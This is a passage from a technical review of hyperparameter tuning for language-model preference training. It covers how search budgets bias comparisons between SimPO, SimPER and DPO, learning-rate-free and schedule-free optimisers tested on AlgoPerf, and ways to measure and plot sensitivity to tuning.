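Developers can also search on a small model and use the best values on a large one. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to model size, so SimPO's 48 runs on a 1-billion-parameter model would take about as much compute as 6 on an 8-billion-parameter model. Searching four learning rates again on the large model would bring the total to the equivalent of 10 large runs. SimPER would still need fewer, at 4, but the gap would be much smaller than 48 to 4.

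This works only if the best values of β and γ are similar in both models. The tuned settings from Pan and colleagues give some indication:

| Model | DPO: β | DPO: learning rate, in millionths | SimPO: β, γ | SimPO: learning rate, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 0.005 | 1.0 | 2.5, 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.005 | 0.8 | 2.5, 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.5, 1.0 | 1.0 |
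| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.5, 1.2 | 1.0 |

SimPO's values barely change from the smaller model to the larger one. DPO's β is the same for the two Base models but differs fivefold between the Instruct models. Model size may not explain that difference, because the models come from different families and each Instruct model was trained on its own responses. Where the values agree, the true best values could still be further apart, because the SimPO search included only two similar values of β and 0.005 was the lowest β in the DPO search. Pan and colleagues did not test how much worse the larger models would perform with the smaller models' settings.

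A small model may also be a poor guide because its scores change too little when the training changes. When Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight objectives, the best scores were within 1.1 points of one another on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but 7.5 points apart on an 8-billion-parameter one. If hyperparameter settings follow the same pattern, noise could easily hide the best setting in a sweep on the small model.

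### More runs give more chances at a lucky score

A larger search usually produces a higher best score. Part of the increase is real, because a larger search is more likely to include a good setting. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) gives the example of RoBERTa, a language model that outperformed its predecessor BERT partly because its developers had a larger tuning budget. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which studies control tasks rather than language models, the best score rose throughout the search, but most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials.

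The rest of the increase is luck. Suppose every setting of an objective is equally good and scores differ only through normally distributed random error. On average, the best of 4 runs will then score about 1.0 standard errors above the true level, the best of 12 about 1.6, and the best of 48 about 2.2. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Jang and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate. If the LC win rate is equally noisy, SimPO's 48 runs would give it a 1.7-point advantage over SimPER's 4, even if the two objectives were equally good.

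That estimate is probably too high. All the models answer the same 805 instructions, so some of the error affects every run equally and cannot favour one setting. Many runs in a grid also use settings too poor to produce the best score. But the standard errors leave out the randomness of training, and including it would increase the advantage.

Choosing the best setting on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes most of the luck, but a larger search still has a real benefit. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) describes repeatedly drawing groups of trained models and picking the one with the best validation score from each. Where validation scores predicted test scores well, larger groups also produced better test scores. A developer who can do only four runs therefore can't count on matching a published SimPO score that took 48.

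Both effects favour objectives with more hyperparameters, so they cannot explain why SimPER led in the original comparison. They may explain some of its deficit in the re-runs. Searching 72 settings to SimPER's four could have given SimPO an advantage of up to 1.9 points by chance, far less than its lead of 6.3 to 8.6 points. DPO led SimPER by only 0.9 to 1.9 points, and its 12 settings could account for about 0.8 points of that lead.

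## Can the learning rate be made tuning-free too?

Xiao and colleagues' four SimPER runs differ only in their learning rate. An optimiser that set the rate automatically would cut those four runs to one. It would also cut a full DPO or SimPO search to a quarter of its runs, so the proportional reduction would be the same for every objective.

D-Adaptation and Prodigy automatically estimate how large the learning rate should be, and schedule-free training removes the need to plan how it declines.

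### Estimating the rate from the distance travelled

Defazio and Mishchenko (2023), in *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation*, start from a known result about convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl and have no false minima. If the gradient's size never exceeds G, the best constant learning rate for n steps of gradient descent is

$$\eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{n}}$$

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. The software can measure gradients as it goes, so G is not a serious obstacle. D is, because nobody knows where the solution lies before training.

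D-Adaptation replaces D with an estimate d that starts very small and can only grow. On a convex function, a step against the gradient always points at least partly towards the solution. If many steps have carried the weights a long way in one direction, the solution therefore cannot lie close to the start. For gradient descent, this gives the bound

$$D \ge \frac{R^2 - \sum_k \ell_k^2}{2R}$$

where R is the straight-line distance between the starting weights and the current ones, and ℓ_k is the length of step k. Ten steps of 0.01 in a straight line give R = 0.1 and a bound of 0.045. If the same ten steps zigzag and end only 0.02 from the start, the bound is −0.015, which is no use.

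The optimiser then repeats four operations:

1. Compute the learning rate with d in place of D.
2. Take a gradient step.
3. Recompute the bound.
4. Raise d to the bound if the bound is higher, and otherwise leave d alone.

While the steps point in the same direction, d grows and the steps get longer, until the weights start to zigzag and d stops growing. The growth can be fast because the limit on the distance from the start doubles with every step, which is a millionfold increase in 20 steps.

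*Prodigy* (Mishchenko and Defazio, 2023) fixes a weakness in this procedure. D-Adaptation divides d by the accumulated size of all past gradients, including those from early steps when d was tiny and the weights barely moved. Prodigy weights each gradient by the value of d at the time, so the early ones count for less. Suppose all gradients have size 1, and d jumps to 1 after 100 steps at 0.001. The next learning rate is 0.10 under D-Adaptation and 1.0 under Prodigy.

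Both methods have Adam versions, in which d multiplied by the schedule replaces the learning rate. The table compares D-Adaptation's final estimates with the hand-tuned rates for six tasks.

| Task | Hand-tuned rate | D-Adaptation's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT language model | 0.001 | 0.00092 |
| RoBERTa language model | 0.001 | 0.00093 |
| ImageNet, convolutional network | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| German–English translation | 0.01 | 0.0039 |
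| MRI reconstruction | 0.0003 | 0.00076 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.001 | 0.0073 |

D-Adaptation matched hand-tuning on all of these except the vision transformer, where its learning rate was seven times higher. Prodigy nearly closed that gap, with an accuracy of 74.63% against 75.4% for tuned Adam, but only after Mishchenko and Defazio halved the weight decay for every method. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step to limit overfitting. On an object detection task, D-Adaptation overfitted until its designers raised the weight decay by 50%. That improved its score by 1.15 points and the hand-tuned baseline's by 0.32, so automating the learning rate can make another setting matter more.

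### Removing the schedule

Most runs raise the learning rate for a short warm-up period and then lower it to zero at the last step. The developer has to fix the number of steps in advance, and a run that stops early has not finished its decay. Defazio and other researchers proposed schedule-free training in 2024 to avoid this. It keeps the learning rate constant and averages the weights instead, using three versions of them:

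- the fast weights z, which take the gradient steps at rate η,
- the averaged weights a, which are the mean of all the fast weights so far and are the model the user gets,
- a blend (1 − b)z + ba, at which the software computes each gradient.

At step t, the newest fast weights make up 1/t of the average. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) explains that the average therefore moves as if its learning rate were falling like 1/t, although η never changes.

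The averaging also reproduces a familiar schedule. A gradient step taken at time t remains in all later fast weights, so after T steps it is present in about T − t of the T versions that make up the average. Its total effect on the final model is proportional to

$$\eta\,\frac{T-t}{T}$$

This is a linear decay to zero, whatever T the user stops at. It doesn't exactly match a conventional run, which would compute its gradients at different weights.

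*Taking the Road Less Scheduled with Adaptive Polyak Steps* (2025) notes that users still have to tune the constant η. The paper replaces η with a Polyak step, a classical rule that divides the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss by the squared size of the gradient. ScheduleFree+, a newer optimiser for large language models, combines averaging with a similar rule. According to the survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), it reached the same loss as a linear decay schedule in 31% less training time, in runs with 1,000 training tokens per parameter.

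ScheduleFree+ has its own settings. Its formula includes the lowest attainable loss, which the user has to know or estimate. It also waits before it starts averaging, and *ScheduleFree+* (2026) recommends a delay twice as long as the warm-up.

| Optimiser | What it sets | What the user or a default still sets |
|---|---|---|
| D-Adaptation (Adam version) | size of the learning rate | starting estimate d₀ (10⁻⁶), schedule and run length, Adam's two averaging constants (0.9 and 0.999), ε (10⁻⁸), weight decay |
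| Prodigy | size of the learning rate | the same, plus a safeguard for runs with warm-up |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | decay of the learning rate | learning rate, warm-up, blend b, averaging constant for squared gradients, weight decay |
| ScheduleFree+ | size and decay of the learning rate | lowest loss, warm-up, delay before averaging, momentum, blend |

The starting estimate d₀ does not seem to need tuning. Defazio and Mishchenko varied it from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻² on 12 small convex problems and found no effect on accuracy. They did not run this test on neural networks.

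### How AlgoPerf tests optimisers

Researchers who introduce an optimiser also choose its baselines, which gives them a conflict of interest. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) made this complaint in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* and proposed a competition, AlgoPerf, as a remedy. Entrants submit a complete training algorithm, and the organisers run it on a fixed set of workloads, each with a model, a dataset and a target score on validation data. They measure how long the algorithm takes to reach each target on standard hardware. The first competition had eight workloads, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and MRI reconstruction.

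AlgoPerf has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, an entrant supplies one search space for all workloads, or a list of five configurations. The organisers try five configurations on each workload and count only the fastest. Under self-tuning, the organisers don't search for good settings. The algorithm may use one fixed configuration everywhere or adjust itself during the run, but any time it spends on tuning counts towards its measured time. In the first competition, self-tuning entries had three times the usual time limit. Under both sets of rules, the organisers repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds and took the median.

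An entry's score is based on the ratio of its time on each workload to the fastest entrant's time. For every value from 1 up to a limit, which was 4 in the first competition, one can calculate the share of workloads on which the entry's ratio is below that value. The score is the average of these shares. An entry that takes exactly twice as long as the fastest on every workload scores 0.67, while one that wins half the workloads and misses the target on the rest scores 0.5, so the score rewards reliability more than occasional speed. It also depends on who else enters, so scores from different competitions are not comparable.

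### Learning-rate-free optimisers on AlgoPerf

The most direct test of D-Adaptation and Prodigy comes from Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* They first ran several learning-rate-free optimisers with their default constants, no schedule and no weight decay. Only one optimiser reached any target, and it reached just one. On translation, Prodigy scored 0.57 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), compared with 30.07 for NAdamW, a variant of Adam. This was a harsh test, because Prodigy's published algorithm includes a decay schedule.

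They then gave the two most promising optimisers, Prodigy and Mechanic, a proper schedule and tuned their other settings. Mechanic is a wrapper that rescales the updates of another optimiser, in this case Adam. For each of three schedule lengths, they tried 200 random configurations, looking for a single one that worked on all eight workloads. AdamW and NAdamW got the same number of trials, although their searches also covered a 500-fold range of learning rates.

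| Optimiser | Learning rate | Score | Targets reached, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | one value for all workloads | 0.498 | 4 |
| NAdamW | one value for all workloads | 0.480 | 5 |
| Prodigy | sets its own | 0.477 | 5 |
| Mechanic | sets its own | 0.469 | 4 |

This is effectively a tie. The three best AdamW configurations from a single search scored 0.498, 0.248 and 0.125 when Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues retrained them with new seeds, so gaps of 0.02 are within the noise. A tie is still disappointing, because Prodigy and Mechanic should have benefited both from a smaller search and from adapting the learning rate to each workload.

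The length of the schedule also still mattered. Prodigy's score fell from 0.477 to 0.245 when the decay ended after a third of the maximum number of steps instead of two thirds. Each Prodigy step also took about 10% longer than an AdamW step.

### Schedule-free training on AlgoPerf

Schedule-free training has done better. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 submissions. Under the self-tuning rules, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the organisers' baseline, training about 8% faster on average. MLCommons, which runs AlgoPerf, names the winners as Defazio, Mishchenko and Alice Yang. Defazio and Mishchenko also designed D-Adaptation and Prodigy.

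The winning entry used a single learning rate for every workload. It was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads that both completed, even though that baseline had five tries at each. The best externally tuned entry, Distributed Shampoo, was about 24% faster still. That gap reflects both tuning and a different algorithm.

The same team also entered a combination of schedule-free training and Prodigy under the external-tuning rules. This entry came closest to removing both the learning rate and its schedule. It reached two of the eight targets, but neither counted, because it was more than four times slower than the fastest entry on one and too slow on a modified version of the other. AdamG, another optimiser designed to need no learning rate, reached no targets under the self-tuning rules. These results are for particular implementations, and a better one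 might do well, but they don't support the idea that combining the two kinds of automation gives the full benefit of both.

A second round of results came out in autumn 2026. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tested 13 self-tuning entries on nine workloads, each with one configuration for all nine and 1.5 times the usual time limit. The new workload trains a language model from scratch on web text. These were the top six:

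| Entry | Score | Targets reached, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (PyTorch) | 0.568 | 6 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 0.519 | 6 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 (PyTorch) | 0.467 | 5 |
| NAdamW baseline (JAX) | 0.451 | 5 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (JAX) | 0.441 | 5 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 0.423 | 4 |

The runner-up used AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. The entry phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it accidentally ran as what was effectively ordinary AdamW. Well-chosen fixed settings for a standard optimiser therefore came close to the best self-tuning entry. D-Adaptation and Prodigy were not among the 13 entries.

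On the language-model workload, the winner missed the target, but the same algorithm in JAX, a different software framework, reached it in 32% of the time limit. The NAdamW baseline took 43%. The ranking also depends on how strict the targets are. With targets 10% easier, the JAX version moved from fifth to first, and the accidental AdamW fell from second to seventh.

### What one setting for everything costs

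Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues also measured how much each hyperparameter matters. They ran 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on all nine workloads. For each hyperparameter, they used the Wasserstein distance to compare the values in the best 10% of runs with all the values tried. This is the average distance the values in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. They divided it by the width of the search range to get an importance score, which is zero if good runs occur evenly across the range.

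The base learning rate was consistently one of the two most important hyperparameters. For NAdamW, the learning rates of the best runs barely overlapped between two speech-recognition models trained on the same dataset, so changing only the model changed the best rate.

The importance score depends partly on the range chosen. It is 0.25 whether the best runs all share one value in the middle of the range or are spread evenly over the bottom half, although the hyperparameter is far easier to set in the second case. The barely overlapping rates are stronger evidence, though each group of best runs contains only about five.

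Retention measures how much speed is kept when all workloads share one configuration. It is the average speed score of the best shared configuration divided by the average score when each workload has its own best configuration. A run's speed score on a workload is 1 if it reached the target exactly at the time limit, 2 if it took half that time, and 0 if it would have needed more than twice the limit.

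| | NAdamW | DiLoCo | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared configuration | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Best configuration for each workload | 1.51 | 1.28 | 1.97 | 1.40 |
| Retention | 65.5% | 61.4% | 47.0% | 41.5% |
| Configurations with average speed of 0.2 or less | 70% | 1% | 71% | 85% |
| Range of learning rates searched | 500-fold | 3-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

NAdamW lost about a third of its speed when it used a shared configuration, and Muon lost more than half. Muon's shared configuration was still faster than DiLoCo's, so high speed retention alone does not make an optimiser a good choice. The search for DiLoCo, which runs AdamW inside a second, slower loop of updates, covered only a threefold range of inner-loop learning rates. That range excluded most of the rates that ruined other optimisers' runs, so DiLoCo may be less robust than it appears.

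### How much of this applies to preference training?

AlgoPerf has no fine-tuning or preference-training workload. Mishchenko and Defazio write that many people already use Prodigy to fine-tune vision and language models, but in their paper's experiments they train models from scratch. The finding that good learning rates differ between workloads probably carries over to fine-tuning and preference training, since the best rates for SimPO and DPO change with the model and data. There are several reasons to doubt that D-Adaptation and Prodigy would find those rates.

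One problem is that d starts at 10⁻⁶ by default in the Adam versions and never falls, and 10⁻⁶ is already the highest rate in the SimPER search. A user could lower d₀ to 10⁻⁸, the smallest value that Defazio and Mishchenko recommend, or multiply the whole schedule by a constant. But choosing that constant by trial and error would amount to tuning a learning rate.

ORPO may also need a more accurate learning rate estimate than translation or MRI reconstruction. D-Adaptation's estimates for those two tasks were off by a factor of about 2.5 without doing harm, but in Dokmeci and colleagues' ORPO runs, changing the learning rate by a similar factor clearly lowered the GSM8K score.

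The most serious problem is that these optimisers are designed to find the rate that minimises the loss quickly, while preference training often has to stop well short of the minimum. If a model can rank every training pair correctly, the DPO loss keeps falling as the leads grow, so no finite distance D reaches its lowest value. This need not break the estimate, since image classifiers have the same property and D-Adaptation worked on several of them. But driving the loss lower usually does less damage to an image classifier than moving a chat model far from its starting point does. The risk is especially high for SimPER, which has no β to limit that movement. Polyak steps, which are based on the gap between the current loss and its lower limit, would probably also be too large for SimPER, because its limit is −1 and the loss stays far above that when training on ordinary chat answers.

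Prodigy would also use some of the memory that SimPER saves. Its estimate compares the current weights with the starting weights, so the software has to keep a copy of the starting model throughout training, much as DPO does with its reference model.

Schedule-free training looks easier to transfer, since it leaves the learning rate under the user's control. It would mainly help in choosing the number of epochs, because an unfinished learning rate decay would no longer degrade the checkpoint after each epoch. The user would still need a learning rate sweep, and published rates for AdamW may be a poor starting point. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues list a search range of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ for Schedule-Free AdamW, and both ends are at least ten times higher than those of the range for NAdamW.

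## How should sensitivity to tuning be measured and reported?

Kasimbeg and colleagues could compare how easy optimisers are to tune because AlgoPerf fixes the tasks and the number of tries. Preference training has no such standard, and most papers on new objectives report only each objective's best score. Users can't tell from that score how much worse the result would be with a default setting or one borrowed from another model. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have developed ways to measure this drop, and most would work for preference objectives with small changes.

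### The gap between a default and the best setting

Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, measure how much tuning improves on a default. Let $R_j(\theta)$ be the expected error on dataset j with hyperparameter settings θ. The tunability on that dataset is

$$d_j = R_j(\theta_{\text{default}}) - R_j(\theta_j^*)$$

where $\theta_j^*$ is the best setting for dataset j and the default is the same for every dataset. The mean or median of $d_j$ over many datasets gives the tunability of the whole method. For a score where higher is better, such as a win rate, the two terms swap places.

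Tunability can also be measured for one hyperparameter at a time. Suppose DPO scores 24 on some dataset with its default β and learning rate, 26 after tuning only the learning rate, 27 after tuning only β, and 28 after tuning both. The total tunability is 4 points. Tuning β alone achieves three quarters of that gain and tuning the learning rate alone achieves half, so the shares need not add up to one. The joint gain, which is the improvement from tuning both over the better of the two single searches, is 1 point.

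A method looks more tunable when its default is poor. In the DPO sweep by Qu and colleagues, tuning β raises LC win rate by 10.5 points if the default is 0.1, but if the default is 0.01, no value they tested does better. To avoid this problem, Probst and colleagues use the setting with the lowest average error over many datasets as the default.

Tunability also depends on the search range. Widening the range can't make the best setting worse, so for a fixed default, it can raise tunability but not lower it. One suggestion is to find the best value on each of many datasets and search between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those values.

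An average can also be misleading. In *High Per Parameter*, Sipper (2022) compared default and tuned settings for 26 classical algorithms on 250 datasets. Each tuned method and each default got 50 trials, so both had the same number of chances at a lucky run. For the random forest classifier, tuning improved accuracy by a median of 0% and a mean of 154%. The default worked well on most datasets but failed badly on a few, and those few account for the high mean. Preference training is very different from running classical algorithms on small datasets, but readers still need the result for every model and dataset, because a median won't show that a default fails on one model in ten.

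### The gap between shared and separate tuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a method's best results depend on tuning it separately for each task. Their measure of sensitivity is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

where E is the set of tasks, h a hyperparameter setting and Γ the score. The first term is the average score when each task gets its own best setting. The second is the average score of the best single setting for all of them. Because their tasks have very different reward scales, they first rescale the scores on each task so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1.

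Apart from that rescaling, Φ equals average tunability as Probst and colleagues define it when the default is the setting with the best average score. With any worse default, average tunability is larger than Φ.

Here is an invented example with two preference objectives, two models and three learning rates. The scores are LC win rates.

| Learning rate | A, model 1 | A, model 2 | A, average | B, model 1 | B, model 2 | B, average |
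|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 12 | 21 | 29 | 24 | 26.5 |
| Medium | 22 | 22 | 22 | 28 | 26 | 27 |
| High | 14 | 28 | 21 | 25 | 27 | 26 |

Method A's best scores on the two models are 30 and 28, which average 29. At its best shared learning rate, it averages 22, so its sensitivity is 7. Method B's best scores are 29 and 27, which average 28. It averages 27 at its best shared rate, so its sensitivity is 1. If a paper reported only peak scores, A would rank first on both models. Someone with a new model and time for one run would be better off with B, provided the new model resembles these two.

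The grid affects this measure less predictably than it affects tunability. If the sweep had included only the medium rate, both methods would have had a sensitivity of 0. If it had included a fourth rate at which A scored 27 on both models, A's sensitivity would have dropped from 7 to 2. The choice of tasks also matters, because adding models on which every setting works well lowers the average gap.

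Adkins and colleagues plot each method's tuned score against its sensitivity. The best shared score is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so users who don't retune are worse off when a change raises sensitivity by more than it raises the tuned score. Moving from B to A raises the tuned score by 1 point and sensitivity by 6, so the best shared score falls by 5 points.

Adkins and colleagues found real cases of this with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO estimates the advantage of each action, or how much better the action is than the model's usual behaviour. Many implementations rescale these estimates to a standard size, partly in the hope that the same hyperparameters will suit more tasks. They tested plain PPO and six variants on five simulated movement tasks, with 625 settings of four hyperparameters and 200 runs of each setting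 on each task.

All three ways of rescaling advantages raised both tuned performance and sensitivity. For the most common one, performance rose more than sensitivity, so its best shared setting also did better than plain PPO's. For the other two, sensitivity rose more than performance, so their best shared setting did worse than plain PPO's. None of the six variants clearly improved both performance and sensitivity. The results hardly changed when Adkins and colleagues left out any one of the five tasks, although the tasks are fairly similar. A change that designers expect to make tuning easier can therefore raise benchmark scores while making tuning more necessary.

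Sensitivity doesn't distinguish a method with one delicate hyperparameter from a method with ten. For that, Adkins and colleagues define the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of hyperparameters that someone must tune for each task to get near peak performance:

$$d = \min |S| \quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_{h\in H_S}\Gamma(e,h) \;\ge\; 0.95\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_{h}\Gamma(e,h)$$

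S is the set of hyperparameters to tune separately for each task, and $H_S$ contains the settings that keep every other hyperparameter at its best shared value. Method B has a dimensionality of 0, because its average of 27 with shared settings is above 26.6, which is 95% of 28. Method A has a dimensionality of 1. DPO would also have a dimensionality of 1 if the scores in its example were averages over several models and its default were the best shared setting, since tuning β alone reaches 27. By this measure, an objective with a β could be as easy to tune as one without.

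The 95% threshold depends on which score counts as zero. Suppose the SFT model in the DPO example scored 10. Preference training then adds at most 18 points, and 95% of that gain corresponds to a score of 27.1. Tuning β alone no longer reaches that score, so the dimensionality rises to 2. For preference training, it is more sensible to measure the gain over the SFT model, because that excludes what the model could do beforehand.

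### The width of the good range

Φ and tunability use only a few scores from each sweep, and neither shows how quickly results fall on either side of the best value. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, measure this for the learning rate η by averaging over a whole range:

$$\text{LR sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\in[a,b]}\big[\min(\ell(\eta),\,\ell_0) - \ell^*\big]$$

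Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss, ℓ* is the lowest loss in the range, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training, which caps the penalty for a run that fails completely. They used seven learning rates from 3e-4 to 3e-1. The DPO loss would be a poor basis for this measure because runs with nearly equal losses can differ by 14 points in win rate. For preference objectives, a better measure is the best benchmark score minus the average score, with the SFT model's score as the floor.

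The range of learning rates tested can determine which method looks more robust, as in the sweep of LoRA and PiSSA by Lee, Ko and colleagues. The table shows the best accuracy minus the average accuracy, without a floor, over different parts of the same eight learning rates.

| Learning rates included | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, 1.1e-5 to 6.3e-3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Lowest four, 1.1e-5 to 3.6e-4 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
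| Middle four, 2e-4 to 1.1e-3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Highest four, 6.3e-4 to 6.3e-3 | 7.1 | 8.0 |

PiSSA looks much more robust at low learning rates and somewhat less robust at high ones, mostly because its best rate is lower. Wortsman and colleagues recommend shifting the range of learning rates along with the best rate to correct for this. They also warn that their measure is meaningless when a change to the method alters what the learning rate does. Changing β in DPO has this effect under plain gradient descent. A method that fails equally at every learning rate has a sensitivity of zero, so the number should always appear next to the curve it summarises.

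Another option is to measure the share of settings that come close to the best result. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small language models from scratch with randomly chosen hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, and at 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. At those rates, random search would need 37 runs at the smaller size and 10 at the larger one for a 95% chance of finding at least one such setting. Widening the search range to include more bad values would lower the share and increase the number of runs needed.

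Wortsman and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sensitivity increasing as models grew. Both findings can be true, since a larger model might have a wider region of good settings and a steeper drop in performance beyond it. The average over a fixed range includes how badly the highest learning rates fail, while the share of good settings leaves out results far from the best. The experiments also differed. Wortsman and colleagues varied only the learning rate and kept the number of training steps the same, while Lourie and colleagues varied several hyperparameters and used more data for larger models. Calling a method "less sensitive" therefore means little without naming the measure.

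The best evidence for DPO comes from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), which tested a dense grid of learning rates and β values on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points in Elo, a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons. With that gap, the best model would beat the worst 84.5% of the time. The worst settings made the model worse than its SFT starting point.

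To compare results across model sizes, they use normalised regret:

$$\text{Regret}_i = \frac{Z_{\max} - Z_i}{Z_{\max} - Z_{\min}}$$

where $Z_i$ is the average standardised benchmark score of setting i. The best setting in the grid has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. This puts every model on the same scale but removes the size of the differences. In a narrow grid where all settings are within a point of one another, the worst still gets a regret of 1.

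### How to draw and read a sweep plot

A sweep plot shows the score at each value of one hyperparameter. The learning rate should go on a logarithmic axis, with each value a constant multiple of the previous one, because good learning rates differ between models by factors rather than fixed amounts. On such an axis, a good region from 3e-7 to 6e-7 looks as wide as one from 3e-6 to 6e-6, and both give the user the same twofold margin for error.

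The range of values tested should be wide enough for the score to fall clearly on both sides of the peak. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common faults in these sweeps. If the best score is at the edge of the range, the peak may lie outside it, and the range should be extended. If the score jumps up at a single value and drops again at the next, the method may be very sensitive, or the values may be too far apart. Testing more values around the peak will show which is the case.

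A good plot also has a horizontal line at the SFT model's score and a separate curve for each model. Separate curves show whether the best setting changes between models. If it does, a user has to search again even when the peaks are wide. A narrow peak that stays in the same place may not require a new search. In one experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, a scaling rule called μParam kept the best learning rate steady as models grew but didn't flatten the curve. They note that a flatter curve has little practical value when the best rate stays the same.

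The plot should show all methods on the same axes and over the same range of learning rates, even if some are expected to fail at some of those rates. If an objective has other hyperparameters, the caption must include how they were set. A DPO curve with β fixed at its default shows what a user gets from tuning only the learning rate. A curve with the best β at each learning rate shows what a full search can achieve, but each point is the best of several runs, so it benefits more from luck than a point on SimPER's curve does.

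Each point also needs more than one random seed. Patterson and colleagues write that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that thirty may be too few when a method occasionally fails. That many runs are often feasible in their field, but usually not in preference training. Comparing two methods at seven learning rates, with three seeds on each of two models, would take 84 runs. At about seven hours per run, close to the time the RMiPO paper reports for SimPER, that would take over three weeks on four GPUs.

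With so few seeds, plotting every run as a dot is better than showing only an average, because one collapse in three runs matters more to a user than the mean. Error bars should be confidence intervals, and the caption should state whether they reflect variation across training seeds, test prompts or both. Patterson and colleagues advise against standard errors, which amount to confidence intervals with a low confidence level and make results look more certain than they are.

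Khorasani and colleagues come closer to this than most work on preference objectives. They print their whole table of learning rates and training lengths, and say it is meant to show sensitivity, not to pick a winner.

Showing that a method is insensitive to tuning takes much more evidence than showing that it is sensitive. One bad result at a reasonable learning rate, repeated over a few seeds, is enough to show sensitivity. Showing insensitivity requires testing many closely spaced values over a wide range, preferably on several models.

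### The best score for a given number of runs

A sweep plot shows where the good settings are, but a user with a limited budget also wants to know how soon a search will find one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, plot the expected best validation score against the number of runs. If a single random run has probability P(V ≤ v) of scoring v or less, then the best of n runs scores v or less only if all n do, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

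$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big[P(V\le v)^n - P(V<v)^n\big]$$

Researchers can estimate P(V ≤ v) as the share of completed runs that score v or less, so the curve requires no extra training.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for any n above 1. It treats the completed runs as if they were the whole population, so it can draw the same run twice. They give an unbiased alternative. With B completed runs, sorted from the lowest score $v_{(1)}$ to the highest $v_{(B)}$, it is

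$$\hat U_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_{(i)}$$

This is the average best score over every possible choice of n different runs. For four invented runs with scores of 10, 14, 18 and 20, the two estimates are:

| Number of runs | Original estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 20.0 |

The bias can change which model appears better. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 25 completed runs, the original estimate ranked the weaker of two text classifiers higher for budgets of 20 to 25 runs.

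These curves are most useful when they cross. Dodge and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a convolutional neural network to classify the sentiment of film reviews, trying 50 random settings for each. The network had the best single result, but logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to ten runs. Similarly, SimPER could be ahead after four runs and SimPO after 48, but no published scores show whether this happens.

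Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, add confidence bands to tuning curves because two samples of 25 runs can give contradictory curves. They prefer the median best score to the mean because a user will do better than the median half the time. The median best of four runs is the 84th percentile of single runs, since 0.84⁴ is about one half. In their experiments with a text classifier, bounding the curve from both sides at 80% confidence took about 6.25 times as many completed runs as the curve covered. At that ratio, a curve covering SimPER's 4 runs would need 25 completed runs, and one covering SimPO's 48 would need 300. Most papers could therefore report a reliable curve only for small tuning budgets, which matter most for a tuning-free objective.

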